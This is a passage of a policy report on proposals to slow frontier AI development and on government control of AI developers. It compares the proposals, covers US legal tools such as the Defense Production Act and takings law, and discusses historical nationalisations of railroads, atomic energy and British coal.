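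As AI and robots take over more work, governments limit how fast companies can deploy new computing power and new robots. They auction permits for this capacity and pay the proceeds to the public as a citizen's dividend. An international body called the Consortium makes some of the largest decisions. For example, it wants publicly released systems to be bad at AI research, and at one point it halts progress in AI capabilities.

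The agreement relies on the threat of what the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can destroy the other's AI data centres but knows it would lose its own in return. The idea comes from nuclear deterrence and is meant to stop either government from breaking the agreement and using its chips to race for superintelligence.

Companies might do well under these rules. A reader's comment beneath the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. That number comes from the group's own economic model and deserves little weight as a prediction. Still, Plan A evidently does not envisage a slowdown that bankrupts the developers, so a government following it would not need to buy them to rescue them.

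### Who would settle disputes between the governments?

In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI system pick up new skills while it is in use. The company has to publish its research, so people around the world soon hear of it. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because they approve models by studying them before release, and a model that keeps learning could change afterwards. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also binds the United States.

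A critique on the forum LessWrong, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), takes this episode as evidence that Plan A is only half a deal. The plan explains how governments would monitor each other's computing power and how they could destroy it, but has almost nothing on how they would decide together what to permit. Plan A expects governments to ban practices that a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers unsafe. The critic replies that international agreements normally exist to replace such bargaining with something more predictable, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure was supposed to do. A joint decision procedure may also be hard to agree on, because two main parties have no natural tiebreaker and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

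An author from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project replied beneath the critique that the group had debated how much structure to prescribe and would gladly adopt a better design if someone proposed one. The author added that even without a design, open research and mutual deterrence would improve on the present situation, and that governments could manage, if imperfectly, case by case.

The critic was unpersuaded, because the missing procedure might keep governments from signing. A leader in Washington or Beijing would have to accept a definite danger, that a rival could wreck much of the economy, to avoid a diffuse and uncertain one. A government might also use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety, particularly if its own economy depended less on AI chips than its rival's did. Nuclear deterrence also has a fairly clear warning signal, since radar can detect missiles in flight,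 whereas warnings of dangerous AI would come from a panel of experts who are known for disagreeing.

The history of arms control gives the AI Futures Project some support. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss compliance with their missile agreements, but it had no power to issue rulings. When the United States complained in the 1980s about a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, the dispute lasted for years, until the Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and later took the radar down. Rivals can therefore maintain an agreement that has no judge. But the missile treaties specified in advance what was forbidden, and the Krasnoyarsk dispute was about whether one building broke a written rule. Under Plan A, governments would have to write many of the rules after signing, as discoveries were made. The critic's objection seems right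 on this point, and it matters for the companies too, because they could not know which research they would be allowed to finish.

China might also not want the deal. The scenario assumes that China is falling behind and fears being overtaken for good. The critique puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and points out that China leads in many other areas, including batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. The AI Futures Project's reply accepts that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but adds that the United States would then have more.

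### Is a company under Plan A still private?

Shareholders of such a company would still choose its managers, collect its profits and sell their shares when they liked, and the company would still decide what products to offer and what to charge. But the American and Chinese governments would both know where its chips were, and its competitors could read its training methods. Chinese officials could end a line of research in California if they bargained hard enough with Washington, and either government could have the company's equipment destroyed over a dispute that did not involve the company.

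The governments might also be able to see what customers do with AI. According to the critique, Plan A lets inspectors read the data passing through AI data centres. It allows some services to promise that they keep no record of customers' requests, but it caps fully protected computing at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The cap for services without that promise is 100 billion, a million times as much. According to the reply, the plan would still work with a much larger protected share. Another commenter doubts that this would help, because governments strong enough to carry out such a plan could agree to drop the protections.

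A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement goes further and argues that a deal with China and private ownership cannot coexist. On this view, a government that believes superintelligence is coming and is as dangerous as the plan assumes would hardly leave it to private companies, and a government that doesn't believe this has no reason to make the deal. But a ceiling is meant to prevent anyone from building the most dangerous systems, so governments may be content to leave the permitted ones in private hands, as they do with many hazardous chemicals. The reader's argument gets stronger as the ceiling rises, because by the late 2030s the permitted systems would be close to superintelligence and it would be much stranger to leave them in private hands.

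A heavily controlled company can still be private for the purposes of civil liability. Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian electricity company, needs a state commission's approval to set its prices. When its power lines started wildfires, victims could still sue it, and in January 2019 it filed for bankruptcy because of their claims. A developer under Plan A would likewise have assets, insurers and shareholders with something to lose. Published research would also give plaintiffs evidence that they usually struggle to obtain.

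The comparison holds less well when governments made the decision that led to the harm. California's commission never told the company to let its lines decay, but under Plan A two governments might approve the training method that later caused an injury. Making the company pay would then do little to improve the decision. Plan A is soft nationalisation if the test is whether officials choose what a developer builds, even though it is designed to keep the companies private and numerous.

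### A partnership of allies

Some proposals would bring frontier work together under the United States and its allies. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests a model for this. Intelsat built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States and ten other countries founded it in 1964, and each member's votes depended on its investment, so the United States began with a majority. Comsat, a private company that Congress had authorised in 1962, was the American member. Its shares traded on the stock market, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

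An AI developer could take Comsat's place, with allied governments and private investors sharing the costs. The degree of state control would depend on whether other developers could carry on as before. If they could, the partnership would be one more competitor and would not slow anything down. To control the pace, its members would have to forbid frontier training outside it. That would leave a single permitted project under several governments, which belongs near the top of the ladder even if private investors hold some of the shares.

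An allied partnership would also leave out China. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Having a second satellite network did no great harm, but a slowdown is supposed to prevent rival blocs from racing towards superintelligence. The partnership could at most be a step towards an agreement with China, like the democratic coordination in Amodei's plan.

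### A treaty to halt

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ computing operations. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times that. Smaller runs, down to 10²² operations, would be allowed but monitored. States would have to gather clusters of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, into facilities that inspectors could watch. They would also outlaw research that could lead towards superintelligence or make compliance harder to verify.

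This design would let people keep using existing AI systems and would not require a state to buy a developer. The state would not need to manage one either, because no frontier projects would remain. It would exercise control through prohibitions, which would apply to far more people than Plan A's controls, including academics and small firms with a few dozen chips. A company could keep its name, owners and older products but lose the business that made it valuable.

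The draft is also the harshest on violators. If a state seemed to be heading for superintelligence, the others could start with sanctions and escalate to sabotage or force. These duties and threats are between governments, so someone injured by an AI system would get nothing from the treaty itself and would have to rely on national law.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who owns the developers | Who decides what they may train | Who inspects | What happens to a violator | Nearest rung |
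|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman | Private investors | Developers, by agreement | To be settled | To be settled | None, unless a law backs it |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Private investors | To be settled | To be settled | To be settled | None yet |
| Amodei | Private investors | Developers at first, then governments | Embedded outside evaluators | Government could block a dangerous system | Regulation and embedded inspectors |
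| AI Futures Project, domestic options | Private investors | Developers, within government limits | Outside auditors and risk assessors | Enforcement under American law | Regulation and embedded inspectors |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Private investors | Governments, by bargaining | Both governments, and the public through open research | Bans, and in the end destruction of data centres | Soft nationalisation |
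| Allied partnership | Governments and private investors | Member governments | Member governments | Depends on whether outside training is illegal | Single state project, if it has a monopoly |
| Draft treaty | Private investors | The treaty, which bans frontier training | An international body and national agencies | Sanctions, then sabotage or force against states | Regulation, as outright prohibition |

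The table has no column for liability because almost none of the proposals cover it. The proposals aim to prevent catastrophes, mainly through limits and inspection, and they leave compensation to existing law.

### Where governments stand

No government has adopted any of these plans. The day after Amodei published his September essay, President Trump played down calls to slow AI development, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, as Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*.

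The Chinese government was responding to more than a proposed slowdown, because Amodei had also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. To Beijing, this looked like a plan to slow everyone while keeping China behind. Xi had himself called for a global framework for governing AI, and China's minister of state security had urged faster work on managing its risks. Beijing might be more receptive to an offer closer to Plan A, in which several countries reach similar capabilities, although that would also require China to let American inspectors into its data centres.

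Trump received Xi at the White House later in September, and the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". In both, the governments speak of exchanging views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

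At home, Trump chose self-regulation. Six companies signed a one-page accord on 29 September, which he called "morally binding". Basu noticed that it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, which leaves room for a stricter regime. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters that it was only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled.

The dialogue made slight progress in November. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would help prepare for a slowdown, since governments cannot enforce a ceiling on capability until they agree on how to measure capability.

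Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November are harder to reconcile. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed on basic safety measures, and that Washington had tightened its restrictions on chip exports just beforehand. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination. Both accounts may be true if the guardrails are loose enough. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) showed that the dispute over chips continued.

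The most specific promise to come out of Shenzhen concerned military AI. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Each government can keep that promise by giving orders to its own armed forces, without controlling private training runs.

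## How could a government take control, and who wants it to?

The slowdown proposals leave AI developers privately owned, but a government might want more control than the proposals provide. In the United States, officials could attach conditions to government purchases, issue orders under the Defense Production Act, negotiate for shares in the developers, or ask Congress to transfer ownership by statute. Most politicians who favour public ownership want it for reasons that have little to do with slowing AI down.

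### Conditions on contracts and purchases

A government can influence a developer by being its customer. Federal agencies choose which models to buy and on what terms, and a company that dislikes the terms can turn the work down. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. This is little for companies that spend billions on data centres, so the threat of losing one would probably not make a developer slow its research.

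More harshly, the Pentagon can label a company a "supply chain risk", and defence contractors may then have to stop using its products in their military work. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with this label unless it gave the military unfettered access to its model, Claude (Axios, *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026). Amodei kept the company's bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. DW quotes him as saying that, as far as the company knew, neither ban had held back the armed forces' use of its models. When Hegseth's deadline passed, the Pentagon chose the label, and Anthropic went to court over it.

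### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth's other threat was to invoke the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three surviving parts. Title I lets the president require a company to accept a government contract and put it ahead of other work, if he considers this necessary for national defence. Title III offers loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and several smaller powers, including one that lets competitors make voluntary agreements under federal supervision. Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. A company that obeys has protection against damages claims.

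The government has already used the act to get information from AI developers. As The Cairo Review recounts, President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to require developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Hegseth's threat went much further, because he wanted to make Anthropic tailor its model to the military's needs.

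It is unsettled whether the act allows this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argues that it depends on what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities help both sides. An order to supply the existing Claude ahead of other customers would resemble the orders that factories have received since the 1950s. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because the regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. The Pentagon might reply that it wanted the same product on different terms. It never issued the order, so no court had to decide.

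The act is also an awkward tool for a slowdown, since Congress designed it to increase production. Its most relevant power is in Title I, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Federal officials used this power in April 2020 to keep scarce medical masks from leaving the country, and a president might similarly try to direct advanced chips away from training runs. But to control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the president would first have to find that it was scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs could not otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market. Wanting to comply with a treaty would not obviously meet those conditions.

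Most of the act's powers expire on 11 December 2026. A stopgap spending law moved the date from 30 September, as set out in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The law took effect in early September, after votes of 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Another extension is likely. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, but has also let it lapse, most recently in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot place new priority contracts but can arguably still place orders under existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders*. A slowdown might have to last for years, so it would need a more durable legal basis.

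Congress may also narrow the act. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April would extend it to September 2031, but would confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, and limit how the act could be used to buy shares. By mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. For now, presidents interpret "national defence" broadly. In October Trump turned to the act to raise fuel production, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) describes.

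### Could a president simply seize a developer?

The original Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court had stopped a president from seizing an industry on his own authority.

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union was about to strike. President Truman feared a shortage of weapons and ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman did not rely on any statute, arguing that his powers as chief executive and commander in chief were enough. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to give such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution,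 and that neither gave him that power.

Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had approved the action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and at its "lowest ebb" when the president went against the will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had provided other procedures for such emergencies and in 1947 had decided against a general power to seize plants in labour disputes.

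A president who sent officials to take over OpenAI would face much the same problem. The owners would point out that Congress once gave presidents a requisition power and then let it expire, although letting a power expire is weaker evidence of what Congress wants than a vote. A few older seizure laws survive. One from 1948 lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces, but it concerns the delivery of "articles or materials", and using it to stop a company from training a model would strain its wording.

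A treaty would not necessarily fill the gap. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president cannot by himself turn a treaty into binding domestic law if the treaty needs legislation to take effect domestically. An agreement that Trump and Xi merely signed would give a president even less to rely on. He would almost certainly need a statute to enforce a slowdown through seizures.

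Youngstown might also protect an AI developer less well than it protected the steel companies. The litigation took under two months, and the owners got the same mills back. Officials who held a developer's model weights for two months could copy them. A court could then order the drives returned, but that would not restore the company's secrets.

### Shares by agreement

A president has much more freedom if the company consents. In June 2026 Trump said aboard Air Force One that government stakes in AI companies would "create almost a partnership with the American public". A few days later he said he would soon meet 12 or 15 executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". Techdirt quotes both remarks from news reports. In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of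 $852 billion.

No transfer of shares appears to have followed. The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed in September was about self-regulation instead.

The control a government gets from a stake depends on its terms. The US government's 10% of Intel came without a board seat. But when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the government received a "golden share" that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. A golden share with a veto over large training runs would give the government a strong way to enforce a slowdown, and investors would keep all the profits. Five per cent of OpenAI without special rights would give the public some wealth but almost no control. Neither stake would by itself stop an injured person from suing the company.

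An agreed transfer also avoids the question of compensation, because a company that gives its shares away would struggle to claim later that the government took them. Techdirt objects that the consent isn't real, and describes the idea as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. Developers need federal goodwill for export licences, power and contracts, so it would be difficult to tell a gift from a payment for protection, and few companies would want to ask a court to decide which it was.

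### Senator Sanders's bill

Congress can take control in ways that a president alone cannot. On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in shares, which would give the public half of each company, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies with other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public's half would be of the AI business only. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund like Norway's, would hold the shares.

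The reasoning is that AI was built on everyone's work. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act bill summary* mentions the books, videos, songs and social media conversations used in training, and quotes Altman on models learning from humanity's "collective experience". On this view, the companies are giving something back, much as oil companies pay to drill on public land.

The bill is also about control. The release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes a seven-member commission that would vote the shares to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. With exactly half the votes, the commission could defeat a shareholder proposal but not pass one alone, so it would need allies to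 replace a board. Even so, the government would have far more control than it has over Intel.

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. That dividend would total $350 billion, which is enough to pay about 340 million Americans that amount. But the developers would have to pay out that much cash every year, or the fund would have to sell shares. His office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares, since a fall in prices would still reduce both the fund and the payments.

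The bill could therefore both help and hinder a slowdown. Sanders said that the American people "must have the ability to slow it down", and the commission could in principle use its votes to do that. But if a treaty cut the value of AI companies by two-thirds, the $1,000 payment would fall to roughly $330, giving every household a small financial reason to oppose the treaty.

Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. It will die when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets that phrase as an early sign of contingency planning rather than an immediate plan.

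### What would the owners be paid?

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use, but it must pay "just compensation". Courts usually define this as fair market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. The owners' hopes for the company's future therefore raise the compensation only to the extent that buyers would pay for them.

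Suppose a developer is worth $900 billion. The United States then joins a treaty that caps AI capabilities, investors stop expecting rapid growth, and the company's value falls to $300 billion. A year later Congress takes all of the company's shares. Under the ordinary rule, the owners receive $300 billion, the market price on the day of the taking. They will object that the government caused the fall and is now profiting from it.

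The law accepts this objection in some cases. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the government may not benefit from a loss of value caused by the prospect of the taking. If fear of a takeover had pushed the developer's price down by a further $40 billion, to $260 billion, the owners could still claim $300 billion. If they could show that the cap and the takeover were a single plan from the start, or that officials imposed the cap to get a lower price, they could argue for close to the full $900 billion. But a cap that bound every developer and came from a real treaty with China would look like a separate measure, and the owners would then get no more than $300 billion.

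The owners could also sue over the cap itself and claim the missing $600 billion. American courts call this a regulatory taking, a rule so burdensome that it amounts to confiscation. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), judges usually weigh the size of the loss, what the owners could reasonably have expected when they invested, and the character of the government's action. Claims often fail this test even when the loss is large. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking that had reduced the value of one owner's land from about $800,000 to $60,000. AI investors would also struggle to argue that a cap was unexpected, because the companies' executives have often asked for regulation.

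A case from the Second World War comes closer to a slowdown. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close, to free miners and equipment for more urgent work. In 1958 the Supreme Court refused the owners compensation, mainly because the government had not taken possession of the mines or used them. A government that only forbids frontier training would be in a similar position. Owners of chips or model weights would have a better claim if the treaty made them hand these over. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that a rule requiring raisin growers to surrender part of their crop was a taking, and that the growers were owed its market value.

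That decision could also cause trouble for the Sanders bill, which would require companies to surrender shares. Sanders calls the transfer a tax, and taxes do not normally require compensation. The title of Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* indicates that the bill frames the levy as a tax on an activity. This may be deliberate, because the Constitution requires a direct tax on property to be divided among the states by population, while a tax on an activity need not be. It is hard to guess how a court would treat a one-time levy that takes half of a few dozen companies. If it found a taking, the government would owe the $7 trillion the fund was supposed to be worth, about a year of federal spending.

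In the example, regulating first makes a takeover $600 billion cheaper, as long as the regulation and the takeover stay legally separate. A developer's shareholders may therefore resist even a modest cap.

### The arguments for and against public ownership

Ackerman, a national security journalist, argues for government control because he considers AI a weapon of mass destruction that a handful of oligarchs should not hold while other people's jobs, freedom and lives are at stake. He points to a draft bill from Anthropic under which regulators would block a model's release only if the expected harm exceeded 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. He also cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The public cannot see inside the companies, so it can't tell whether they are building something that could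 cause human extinction or exaggerating the danger to sell shares. Ackerman thinks either possibility should disqualify them from controlling AI.

He is less fair about the threshold, which he describes as permission to kill up to 50 people. A rule about when regulators may block a release does not excuse harm below that level, and the families of 49 victims could still sue. His point about visibility is stronger, but it is at least as good an argument for inspectors as for a change of owner. Public ownership would do most to address his complaint about power, since it would take the profits and the final decisions away from the present owners.

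Adam Thierer makes the opposite case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships "soft" nationalisation. He rejects both because they rest on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He argues that markets are a process of discovery in which companies try out ideas and the bad ones fail, whereas officials who co-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms deserved support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses were socially desirable. Thierer also warns that past state control of communications technology harmed free speech. He would address AI's risks through general regulation and the distribution of wealth through broad taxes.

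The claim that public ownership slows innovation will not persuade people who want a slowdown, because slower innovation is what they are asking for. Thierer's other concern, a conflict of interest, should trouble them more. A government that owned half of every leading developer would also be the regulator that decides whether their models are safe to sell, and it would lose money each time it refused approval. General regulation avoids that conflict, and most of the slowdown proposals recommend it.

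The people who want public ownership and the people who want a slowdown are mostly different groups. Trump talks about sharing wealth while urging the industry to go faster. Sanders wants both shared wealth and democratic control, and mentions slowing down in a single line. Ackerman is mainly concerned with who holds power. If the United States comes to own part of its AI industry in the next few years, the most likely reason is money, and the terms of ownership may then be poorly suited to restraining anyone.

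### How China directs its developers without owning them

Besides their regulatory powers and party channels, Chinese officials have commercial levers over developers, according to the Cairo Review. The state buys a lot of computing and AI services, builds its own large computing centres, and draws private firms into projects with state-owned enterprises. It can also take small stakes that carry substantial rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models, and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

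Beijing also has a reason to avoid nationalising AI developers. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private companies in the economy, and the Cairo Review suggests that officials fear a nationalised developer would lose its best engineers and fall behind. In its view, they would consider a takeover only in unusual circumstances, such as a vital company resisting guidance, a serious accident or a crisis over Taiwan. Even then, they would probably start with tighter licensing and direct instructions.

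This creates a problem for any agreement that treats the two countries alike. If both promised to nationalise their frontier developers, the United States would have to pass a statute and pay the owners hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas China could transfer the shares to the state and leave much else unchanged. If both promised not to nationalise, China would keep nearly all of its influence over its developers, while the United States would give up an option it might need. An agreement would do better to specify each government's powers than who owns the developers. For instance, it could require each government to be able to stop a training run within a day and prove to the other that it has done so.

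American courts would still make the two sides unequal. A US developer can challenge an order, as Anthropic did, and a judge may suspend it for months, so Beijing might reasonably doubt that Washington can keep its word. A Chinese developer has no realistic way to defy the party, but outsiders have little chance of learning what the party has told it to do. The Cairo Review warns that each country tends to read the other's controls over AI companies as preparation for military use. Even controls meant to enforce a slowdown could look like that from abroad, unless the government explained them to the other side beforehand.

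## What happened when governments took over strategic industries before?

Governments have taken over industries that they considered too important to leave in private hands. This section covers five: American railroads, atomic energy and airport screening, and British coal and steel. None of these takeovers was an attempt to slow a technology under a treaty, so they bear on AI only by analogy. They are better evidence of who pays when a business under state control injures someone.

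### American railroads, 1917 to 1920

In late 1917 the United States was at war, and loaded freight cars were piling up outside the Atlantic ports. The railroads tried to coordinate through a voluntary board, but the law forbade them to pool their traffic and revenue. President Wilson took control of the railroads on 28 December under a 1916 wartime statute, and William McAdoo, as Director General of Railroads, ran them as one system.

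Shareholders kept their title, and the government guaranteed each company a yearly rent equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The rents totalled more than $900 million a year. McAdoo raised both wages and freight rates, but costs rose faster than income, and the government lost over $1 billion in 26 months.

The leading ruling on liability, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Missouri Pacific Railroad Company et al. v. Ault* (1921), began as a wage dispute. Ault lost his job on the Missouri Pacific in July 1918, seven months into federal control, and did not receive the $50 he was owed. An Arkansas statute gave employers seven days to pay a discharged worker, after which his wages continued as a penalty until the employer paid. A jury awarded Ault the $50 and a penalty of $390, and the Arkansas courts held both the company and the Director General liable.

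Justice Louis Brandeis, writing for the Court, dismissed the company from the case. Its managers had been required to cut their ties with it and work only for the government, so it had no power over the trains or the staff. Ault argued that holding the company liable would not harm it, since the government would have to reimburse it. Brandeis replied that making a company liable for acts it could not control would be a radical step, and that Congress would have had to clearly provide for it.

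The government did have to pay the wages, because Congress had provided that railroads under federal control would keep their existing liabilities and could not escape them by claiming to be an arm of the government. An injured passenger could therefore sue much as before, but could not seize railroad property to collect a judgment. The money came from the railroad's operating receipts instead.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck out the $390, so Ault lost almost 90% of his award. In its view, Congress had agreed that the government would compensate people but not that it could be punished, which also ruled out double damages. In a companion case, *Norfolk-Southern Railroad v. Owens*, the Court relieved a company of a $21 state penalty for a late delivery during federal control. Under the two rulings, neither the government nor the companies had to pay such penalties.

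McAdoo had ordered his officials to punish the employees responsible for wilful violations, and Brandeis thought this more effective than having the government fine itself. He may have been right, since a fine paid from public funds is a poor way to discipline an employee. But punishing employees works only if their superiors want to find fault, and it does little when the superiors made the mistake.

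A far larger claim followed in October 1918, when sparks from trains helped start fires in northern Minnesota that killed about 450 people and destroyed the town of Cloquet. Survivors sued the Director General. The government settled most claims for half the assessed loss or less, and Congress did not vote to make up the difference until 1935. Still, a private railroad facing the same claims might have gone bankrupt and paid less.

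Congress rejected the rail unions' plan for permanent public ownership and returned the railroads to their owners on 1 March 1920. The law that returned them also let people keep suing a federal agent, for up to two years, over injuries from the period of government control.

### American atomic energy, 1946 to 1954

The United States had hardly any private atomic industry to take over in 1946, because the government had built the bomb plants itself during the war. Congress had to decide who would control them while diplomats argued over the Baruch Plan for international ownership. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all bomb material and nearly all the plants that could make it.

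The act also created a monopoly on knowledge. Information about bombs and bomb material was secret as soon as anyone produced it, even someone who had never worked for the government. Sharing that information with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

When the US government took over atomic energy in 1946, few private owners had anything to sell. The Atomic Energy Act cancelled patents on atomic weapons and on making bomb material, and offered the holders compensation. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission agreed to pay $300,000 for a process that the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues had patented before the war.

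Private organisations did most of the work under this monopoly. When the commission took over from the army in January 1947, it inherited about 4,000 civilian government employees and nearly 38,000 contractor employees. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory. The government owned the buildings, set the programme and generally promised to cover the contractors' liabilities.

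By coincidence, Truman signed the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for many kinds of negligence, one day after the Atomic Energy Act. Ranchers in Utah sued under it after thousands of their sheep died in the spring of 1953, downwind of the commission's bomb tests in Nevada. The judge, Sherman Christensen, ruled against them in 1956, relying on government experts who said radiation had not killed the animals. In 1982 he concluded that the government had deceived his court by withholding evidence, and ordered a new trial. An appeals court overturned that order, and the ranchers never received any compensation. The commission had run the tests and controlled much of the evidence about their effects, and a secret state AI project would put injured people in a similar position.

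The government began to loosen its monopoly when the Eisenhower administration wanted an American nuclear power industry to compete with British and Soviet reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and run reactors under licence, although the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. Many companies still held off until the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability for accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the new industry until Congress split up the agency in 1974.

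The US government's monopoly on nuclear technology is the closest of the five cases to a government holding back a technology, because for eight years no American company could own a power reactor. But the government restricted only private use. Its stockpile grew from about nine bombs in 1946 to about 1,700 in 1954. A state monopoly on AI could similarly delay commercial products while military systems advanced faster than before.

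### British coal and the Aberfan disaster

Coal supplied about 90% of Britain's energy after the Second World War, and some 800 private companies mined it. Many pits were old, and miners had distrusted the owners since the wage cuts of the 1920s. The Labour Party won the 1945 election promising to nationalise the industry. On 1 January 1947 the mines passed to the National Coal Board, a public corporation whose members were chosen by a minister. A tribunal valued the main mining assets at about £165 million, and the owners received that amount in government stock.

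Anyone the board injured could sue it as they would an ordinary company, because English courts treated public corporations of this kind as separate from the Crown. The board is therefore a useful test of how well liability works against a state-owned business without immunity.

On 21 October 1966 a heap of colliery waste slid down a mountain onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and buried its junior school. It killed 144 people, 116 of them children. McLean (2009) lists the warnings in *Lessons from the Aberfan Disaster and Its Aftermath*. The National Coal Board had put the tip over springs marked on the Ordnance Survey map. Waste had already slid there in 1944 and 1963, and the local council had complained in writing about slurry behind the school. The board had no policy on where or how to tip.

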